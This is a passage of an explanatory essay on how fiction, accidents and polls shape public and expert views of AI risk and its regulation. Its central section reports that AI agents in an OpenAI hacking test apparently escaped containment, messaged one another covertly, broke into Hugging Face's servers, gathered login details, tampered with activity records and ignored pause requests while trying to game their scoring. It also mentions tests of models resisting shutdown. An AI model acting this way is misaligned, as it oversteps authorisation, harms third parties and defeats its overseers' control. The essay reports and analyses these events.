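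A sceptic could also object that the starting figure came from films, since the 5 percent in these examples is a typical answer from AI researchers, whom films may have influenced too. The objection is fair, and no calculation of this kind can answer it, because every such calculation needs a starting figure. That is a reason to treat any such number as uncertain, but choosing zero would need as much support as choosing 5 percent.

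Where an idea came from also doesn't determine whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later said that Wells had helped him see what it would mean. Experiments on uranium showed that Szilard was right, and they would have had the same results if Wells had never written the novel.

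Researchers can test parts of the case about AI in a similar way, for instance by checking whether a system obstructs its operators when they try to switch it off. But developers train language models on human writing, which includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists in a test may be imitating those stories, a complication with no parallel in physics. Imitation would make the test weaker evidence that all advanced AI tends towards self-preservation, but the model could still be dangerous if it controlled something important.

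## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and what it did to opinion

Until July 2026, the fear that AI might escape human control rested mainly on arguments, laboratory tests and stories. That month, hundreds of AI agents, programs that work through a task by themselves, got out of a closed test at OpenAI. Without being told to, they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for researchers to share. The break-in is a chance to see whether a real event changes which AI harms people take seriously.

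### What the agents did

The test was a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each one, an agent must break into a practice program and bring back a hidden code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the exercises with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and agents stuck on them found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

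The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym would score them.

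The agents broke in because they were mistaken about how they would be scored. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, explains that the agents found a way to produce the right code for any exercise within four hours. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to expect that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the code and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face to find clues. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

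In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on stealing solutions to the exercises. In August it added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right code, which brought its account closer to the investigators' view.

The direct damage was modest for an attack of this size. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its models four days later.

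Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company mostly limited their investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July. They had to rely on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that it removed nothing important without saying so. Their count of agents is probably about right, because it comes from the messages themselves. The agents' motive is less certain, because the investigators inferred it from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

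### How closely it resembled a film

Parts of the story resembled science fiction. Agents escaped from confinement, found one another and worked together in secret. One took charge and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some put their own exercises at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". Agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A reporter for Fortune (2026), who read a printed copy of Hugging Face's 23-page report, called the report a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

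The resemblance ends with the agents' motive, which was to pass a test. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. They were also poorly coordinated, getting in each other's way and ignoring each other's requests to pause. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway.

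People had also created the conditions for the attack. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to break into another company's servers. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued that "gone rogue" was the wrong description and distracted from the real problem. But many people heard that description first. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement, which had not used the word "rogue".

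The case for worrying about loss of control does not depend on malice, so the agents' lack of malice is only limited reassurance. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own exercises and begun collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. This looks much like instrumental convergence, since both would help with almost any goal.

### A small accident with a large meaning

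Three Mile Island, Slovic's standard example of signal value, is a useful parallel because that accident also did little direct harm. It alarmed people because they learned that trained operators had misread their own reactor for hours while its core melted.

OpenAI's staff had misunderstood their own system for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who later handled the security response did not know about the board or understand its significance. In early July, they repaired the system the agents had been using, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

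Fiction had prepared the public in both cases. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, opened in American cinemas 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. A character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable, and Three Mile Island is in Pennsylvania. The likeness made the accident more memorable but had no bearing on whether the reactor was safe.

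The break-in is strong evidence that at least one leading AI company could not reliably contain its most capable agents. If it could, an attack by hundreds of them that OpenAI took days to recognise would have been very unlikely. The break-in also weakens the objection, common among people who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction, that AI is not a threat yet. It is much weaker evidence that AI will destroy humanity, because an accident like this could easily happen whether companies learn from it and tighten their controls or never gain adequate control.

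There are two reasons to expect a weaker public reaction than after Three Mile Island in 1979. More than 100,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island, while the break-in displaced nobody and few Americans had any dealings with Hugging Face. The effect of Three Mile Island is also easy to exaggerate, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. An AI accident could likewise get the credit for a change that was already under way.

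### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

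The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects what it calls "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

California's lawyers use the comparison with fiction to keep the blame on OpenAI, which would have a better excuse if machines had turned on their makers in a way nobody could predict. Speakers at the UN had used the same comparison to make a danger seem unreal. The lawyers do not doubt the danger, and they quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

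The complaint also makes the July attack look less like an isolated accident. It alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations yet, and the testing cases may vary greatly in seriousness. The two sides seem to disagree about who noticed the July attack first. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but in its August account OpenAI says that its own security alert caught the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face.

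A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The break-in had signal value for state governments, whether or not it had much for the public.

### Whether public opinion moved

The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives.

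| Effect on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion worsened by 11 points in the year before the break-in and hardly changed in the six months around it. Anyone comparing only April 2025 with September 2026 might blame the agents for a change that happened before they escaped.

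The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is nearly five points, so they could have missed a small real change in either direction. The question was also about daily life, and a person could conclude from the break-in that AI companies cannot control their agents and still expect AI to be more help than trouble at work or at home. The flat result is therefore good evidence that people's general view of AI did not change much, but poor evidence about what they think of loss of control.

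In September, Quinnipiac found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Its March release contains no such question to compare with this 73 percent total. YouGov's 43 percent from June 2025 is not a fair baseline, because YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, a more extreme outcome than a potential threat. People also readily expressed concern before the break-in. In March, Quinnipiac found 80 percent very or somewhat concerned about AI in general.

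Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. The question measured worry rather than expectation, so that reading is reasonable if "believe" means only thinking it possible.

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous agents doing so. Some of the 73 percent may have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government with AI, not of AI beyond anyone's control. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about human misuse. The result doesn't support the word "much", because the question counts someone who finds misuse only slightly more worrying the same as someone who thinks autonomous agents are harmless.

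Human misuse still ranked first two months after hundreds of agents had attacked a company on their own. This fits the UCL survey, in which malicious use was AI researchers' most common worry. But there is no earlier answer to the same question, so nobody can tell whether the 33 percent had risen or fallen since the spring.

### Other polls from the summer and autumn

Polls on the pace of AI development show no jump either. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 Americans from 25 to 27 July, within a week of OpenAI's announcement, and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a figure of 71 percent from another YouGov poll in May. A fall in concern after the break-in would be surprising, and a difference in wording or answer options could easily produce an eight-point gap, so the two figures should not be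 treated as a trend.

Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports a figure of 64 percent from an AP-NORC poll published in October. YouGov's July result was almost identical, but because the polls came from different pollsters, the similarity cannot show that opinion stayed the same.

Polls about AI harming people were more dramatic, at least in the headlines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in the same week. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported what is apparently the same poll, by Politico, but said about two-thirds of respondents saw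 a "moderate risk". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further than either. Seeing a moderate risk is very different from being terrified, so readers who saw only Landymore's headline would have had a very different idea of what their neighbours believe. This is an example of social amplification of risk in which the coverage amplified a poll rather than the accident itself.

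Publication dates can also mislead. In mid-September the Pew Research Center reported that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, but Roser's notes show that Pew collected the answers between 22 and 28 June, before the break-in. Ipsos conducted a poll after the break-in, from 9 to 13 October, in which 17 percent called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2 percent called it an "extremely good" one. This result, too, can show a change only when compared with an earlier one that used the same wording.

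An average can also stay stable while groups change their views sharply in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Americans' confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46 percent in the summer of 2026, almost the same as in late 2024. But confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Much of the shift probably came before July, and because the survey ran from early July to the start of August, some people answered before they could have heard about the break-in. Quinnipiac's steady 53 to 55 percent is likewise compatible with some groups becoming more alarmed and others less.

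### What else could have changed people's minds

Even if polls had shown a clear jump in September, the break-in would not have been the only possible cause. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and the debate about competition with China. The Express Tribune linked its poll to warnings from industry figures. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of public warnings. Americans were also in the middle of an election campaign, new AI products were appearing, and many people were worried about their jobs.

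The break-in may have prompted some of these warnings, and it certainly prompted OpenAI's "warning shot" statement. If an accident leads executives to issue warnings that alarm the public, that alarm is part of the accident's signal value, even among people who have never heard of Hugging Face. But executives had warned about AI for years before July, and some would have done so again in September without any accident. The polls cannot separate the break-in's influence from that of warnings that would have come anyway.

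It is also unclear how seriously the public takes such warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust could lead people to dismiss a warning as publicity for a powerful product. It could also make the danger seem greater, since people tend to see a hazard as riskier when they distrust those managing it.

A pollster could have run a better test by asking the same people about loss of control in June and again in late July, before the September warnings, and checking which of them had heard about the break-in. Even then, comparing those who had heard with those who hadn't would need care, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving a random half of its participants a neutral account of the break-in, although by September many in the other half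 would already have known about it.

There is even less evidence on experts. Khlaaf, OpenAI and the METR investigators have published their views, but individual reactions cannot show how opinion in the field has changed. Sacher and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's staff in August, after the break-in, but asked mainly about capabilities and the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its estimates of AI-caused disasters in May and June, weeks before the agents escaped. If the institute puts the same questions to the same experts again, their answers will be a better measure than headlines of how much the break-in changed expert opinion.

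## How perceived risk sets the agenda for law and regulation

Governments have limited money, staff and time, so they have to put some hazards ahead of others. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined how well its priorities matched the dangers. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) describes how about 75 EPA managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage, and damage to property and other aspects of welfare. When they looked at national opinion polls, they found that the agency's priorities and legal powers followed public concern more closely than their own estimates of risk.

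| Problem | EPA staff's ranking | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low |

Hazardous waste has several of the qualities that make people dread a risk. Residents near a site did not choose the risk, polluted groundwater can stay polluted for a very long time, and there is usually a company to blame. In the polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, though only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Indoor air pollution reaches nearly everyone, but it comes from familiar sources and has no obvious culprit.

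The public ranked global warming last of the 15 problems. Frederick Allen, who worked on the study, thought this was partly because its consequences were far off and beyond ordinary experience, and so hard to imagine. A government that follows public concern can therefore miss a serious hazard as well as overreact to a minor one.

The staff's ranking, however, was based on their pooled judgements rather than measurement, and all of them were surprised by some of the results. They also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, repeated the report's warning that the agency's own attention may have kept some risks low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later cited EPA's Science Advisory Board for the same conclusion about funding. But the board had reviewed the 1987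 study, so its support was only partly independent.

Public fears could shape the EPA's priorities even if officials did not share them, because voters elect Congress, Congress writes the laws, and the EPA has to spend its budget on what the laws require.

### From a local scare to a national law

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how concern about one hazard can grow until lawmakers act. An availability cascade combines an informational cascade with a reputational one. In the first, people who know little about a risk take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, then repeat those beliefs, which gives the next person more apparent evidence. In the second, people with doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree because dissent would hurt their reputations. Both processes give people more examples to recall, so the availability heuristic makes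 the risk seem more likely.

This can happen without anyone being foolish. A resident who cannot test the groundwater has good reason to listen to the neighbours, and the belief that spreads may be true. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and they accept that such campaigns often draw attention to neglected problems.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway at Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, then sold the land to the local school board for $1. A neighbourhood grew up around the site. In 1976 the canal overflowed after years of heavy rain, and the local press began reporting residents' fears. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door and once took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

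In August 1978 the state tried to relocate pregnant women and children under two, and the residents who would be left behind asked why they were considered safe. A study commissioned by the Justice Department later found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before other scientists had checked it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. The study turned out to be flawed, but people who questioned such findings at the time risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

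By 1980, 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion in spending over five years. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the story broke. This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which a law passes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood briefly coincide. An accident can draw attention to a problem and change the political mood, but someone must already have prepared a proposal.

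Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. But a later study by New York's health department, published in 2011, found more premature births than expected among babies born in the area before the evacuation, which makes Love Canal a less clear example of a false alarm.

### Data centres on the ballot

AI companies need data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. People who live near one can see it, hear its cooling systems and blame it for their electricity bill. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of them were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The industry lost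 all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

Some measures were stricter than others. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others approved outright bans. A Wisconsin measure only requires voters' approval for developments costing more than $450 million, and several votes in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the result by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted planned ones. Mahoney also reports that citizens, rather than officials, proposed more than half of the measures. Towns where residents have organised a vote are probably more hostile to data centres than average, so national polls are a better guide to public opinion.

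In a January 2026 Politico poll of 2,093 adults, 37 percent supported a new data centre within three miles of their home and 28 percent opposed it (Plautz and Marshall, *What do people know about data centers?*, 2026). By October, opposition had risen to 50 percent, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In the spring, opposition was 49 percent in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and 71 percent in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Much of the difference between pollsters probably comes from the answer options, since about a third of respondents took a neutral position in the January Politico poll and in Annenberg's, but hardly anyone did in Gallup's. The rise from 28 to 50 percent is better evidence of a real change, because the same pollster asked about the same distance both times.

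Gallup also asked about nuclear power plants, the standard example of a dreaded hazard, and only 53 percent opposed having one in their area. Dread is therefore a poor explanation for the opposition to data centres.

Electricity bills look like a better explanation for opposition to data centres. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that in Politico's January poll, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as the main drawback of data centres, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. Support for a local data centre fell from 37 to 23 percent if it would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. In Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, the pollster Mike Greenfield says opposition is "mostly about energy costs", whether or not people are right to make the connection.

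But mentioning a price in a question prompts people to think about it. When Gallup let opponents give reasons in their own words, about a fifth mentioned economic costs of any kind, including higher bills, while half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy.

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans designed by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. This link shrank by about half when Ansolabehere accounted for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, but the term is so broad that the question may just measure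 whether people want the building.

### Are voters right about their bills?

Whether data centres have raised electricity prices depends on the place and the period. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* reports a study by EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. It found that average US retail rates between 2015 and 2024 were modestly lower than they would have been without data centres. This can happen because a large new customer helps to pay for power plants and lines that a utility has to maintain anyway. But simple comparisons between states can mislead. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) notes that data centres tended to go to states where prices had stayed relatively low, which would make them look harmless even if they had raised prices.

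National averages also hide regional differences. The research firm Rhodium Group found that planned data centres had already raised prices in PJM, a regional electricity market that includes most of Ohio and part of Illinois. Many of the people who voted in November therefore lived where the evidence best supports the fear of higher bills.

It may become better founded elsewhere. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres announced in Texas. In one representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour. For a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is $16.40 a month, more than the $10 at which support halved in Politico's poll. New gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents.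 But companies often announce projects they never build, so the full increase may not happen.

Opposition to data centres has some features of an availability cascade. It grew quickly, campaigners encouraged it, and almost all of the 579 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres in battleground races were negative, according to Politico. Feelings about politicians also affect opinion. In a January poll, 49 percent of people who had backed Kamala Harris supported building more data centres, but only 28 percent did when the question described the plan as Donald Trump's. Still, electricity prices rose 6.7 percent in 2025, faster than inflation, and people would have noticed that without any campaign. The polls don't show how much of what people believe comes from their own bills and how much from other people.

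Politicians responded quickly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a one-year halt to new data centre projects. In March, technology companies voluntarily agreed with Trump to generate or supply their own electricity, and in October he encouraged developers to pay local communities a "dividend".

### How loss of control entered the law

Loss of control over AI does not raise anyone's monthly bills, and few voters rank any AI issue among their most important. Specialists and officials nevertheless wrote the risk into rules in California and the European Union (EU). Most Americans would probably not have objected, since 65 percent told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But legislators cannot infer from a general wish for regulation which harm to address first.

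California's first attempt was a 2024 bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, told the *Financial Times* that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after publicly distinguishing AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report influenced a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025.

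SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way it lists is for the model to evade its developer's or user's control. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

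One type of critical incident is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in would not count as this type because it hurt nobody physically, but it might count as another, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. Legislators had defined much of this new risk by the injuries they use to measure older risks, which leaves out accidents that matter mainly for their signal value.

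The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign must assess each of these models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, reduce the risk to that level, report their assessment to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

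Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants. A draft from March 2025 kept loss of control on the compulsory list but made assessing some risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested.

In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots that began by mentioning Frankenstein's monster and the robots of Karel Čapek, and suggested that advanced robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons". In 2018 more than 150 experts replied in an open letter that this view of robots was "distorted by Science-Fiction". They had a point about the robots of the time, but that did not settle whether future systems could be dangerous.

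Comparing loss of control to fiction did not keep it out of the law, but it may have weakened the rules. SB 53 omits the liability for catastrophic harm that Ng had attacked. Opponents had also argued that SB 1047 would burden smaller companies and developers who share their models freely, so the comparison with fiction cannot be the only reason for the change.

Kuran and Sunstein's reputational process can also suppress a concern. If officials expect ridicule for mentioning rogue AI, those who worry about it will keep quiet, and the worry will look rarer than it is. Specialists may face the opposite pressure. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades that affect only a small group, and AI safety researchers who read one another's work and share funders could be such a group. Nobody has shown that a cascade produced the concern about loss of control, but rules written by experts could still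 reflect one.

### Presidents who watched films

A president can change the agenda without waiting for the public or a panel of experts. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

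The film prompted Reagan's question, and Vessey's staff answered it. Some officials had been concerned about military computers since the 1960s, so Reagan's interest could advance existing proposals. His belief was also useful because he checked it. If he had taken the film as evidence, he might have ordered a search for teenage hackers and ignored foreign spies.

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is weaker. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the two of them had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden was not already concerned about AI, he found "plenty more to worry about" in the film. But Biden had been meeting AI experts for months, and leading companies had made voluntary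 safety commitments to the White House within days of the film's release. He had also seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning. The film may have strengthened his concern, but it did not start the policy.

Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. His later statements show how quickly a leader's public position can shift. The Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that on 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust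 regulation", Bloomberg reported.

His tone changed more than his position on binding rules. His statements do not show whether the break-in or something else influenced him, or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. A president may call a danger a hoax because he doubts it, or because he does not want to regulate an industry he supports.

### Whose ranking should count?

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued that experts need more protection from public fear because it can misdirect government. One of his examples is a New Hampshire waste dump that was already clean enough for a child to safely eat small amounts of its soil 70 days a year. A court case concerned a further $9.3 million cleanup to raise this to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer proposed a small, respected group of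 civil servants, insulated from political pressure, to compare hazards across agencies and move money to where it would save more lives.

Kuran and Sunstein also want to insulate civil servants from sudden public demands, and they propose a public database of scientific information about risks. They think decisions should reflect people's considered values, including how much uncertainty people will tolerate, as well as expert judgment.

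Slovic objects that experts cannot keep values out of a risk estimate. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer as measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per thousand miners. Both figures are correct. A mining company might prefer the first and a miner's family the second, and no statistician can say which preference is right. Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that death counts omit, such as whether people consented to a hazard and whether those who bear it also benefit. The EPA's staff left out such concerns in 1987, and the agency's head, Lee Thomas, acknowledged that it would have to keep them in mind.

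For data centres, each side is right about a different part of the problem. Voters are poorly placed to work out why their bills have risen. About a quarter of the people in Politico's January poll did not know what a data centre was or misidentified its main function. An insulated regulator could decide who should pay for new power lines, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that the increase for households would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64 if data centres did not share transmission costs. A town that bans a data centre may have little effect on its bills, because it shares a regional electricity market with towns that allow them.

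However, no regulator can calculate whether residents should have to live beside a noisy industrial building to benefit customers elsewhere. Mahoney describes campaigners in Black communities who want not only protection from pollution but also a say over whether polluting facilities go up near them at all. A local vote is a reasonable way to give or refuse that consent, but it can still produce an unfair result if companies respond by building where residents are less able to organise.

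Breyer's approach is harder to apply to loss of control. His group of civil servants would compare hazards using good evidence about each, but superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction have differed about eightfold. Many of the people who know the most about the technology work for the companies a regulator would oversee. The group would have to choose which experts to believe, and that choice could easily become political.

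Counting deaths does not necessarily favour ignoring the risk, either. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100, the lower of the two, implies 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, or about 400,000 a year. A cost-benefit analyst who accepted that figure would rank AI near the top of the list of risks, and one who thought it ten times too high would still count 40,000 deaths a year. The method's precise answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check.

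Slovic's approach does not depend on that number being exact. A few companies are imposing the risk on everyone else, the possible harm is catastrophic, and most people have had no chance to consent. Those are reasons to regulate even if the probability is low, just as they are reasons to regulate nuclear power more strictly than its average death toll would suggest. But if respecting public judgement means following voters' priorities, the same approach would have governments address the cost of living before loss of control over AI.

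SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess the danger of a catastrophe and to report what goes wrong, so that outside experts can check this information and the public can object. This avoids part of the dispute, because the state does not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is. It is a sensible first step when experts disagree so widely, but it lets the companies choose how much risk everyone else will bear. The EU's code also lets companies propose their own limits, though they have to justify them to the AI Office. Neither arrangement gives the public the direct veto that voters in Ohio used against data centres.

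## What moves people's risk estimates, and whether it makes them more accurate

Whether governments follow public fear or expert estimates, the beliefs they follow may be wrong. Many people try to change those beliefs, and studies of their efforts usually measure how far the average answer moves. This measures persuasion rather than calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of them.

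A talk that raises its audience's estimate of the risk of an AI disaster from 10 to 30 percent is persuasive, but it makes them more accurate only if 10 percent was too low. A method that improves accuracy should raise people's estimates for events that later happen and lower them for events that don't. Researchers can test for this when they already know the facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Because the theories were unfounded, the participants' beliefs became more accurate. Nobody yet knows whether an AI catastrophe will happen, so researchers can't tell from a change in people's estimates alone whether those estimates have become more accurate.

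### An evening at Harvard

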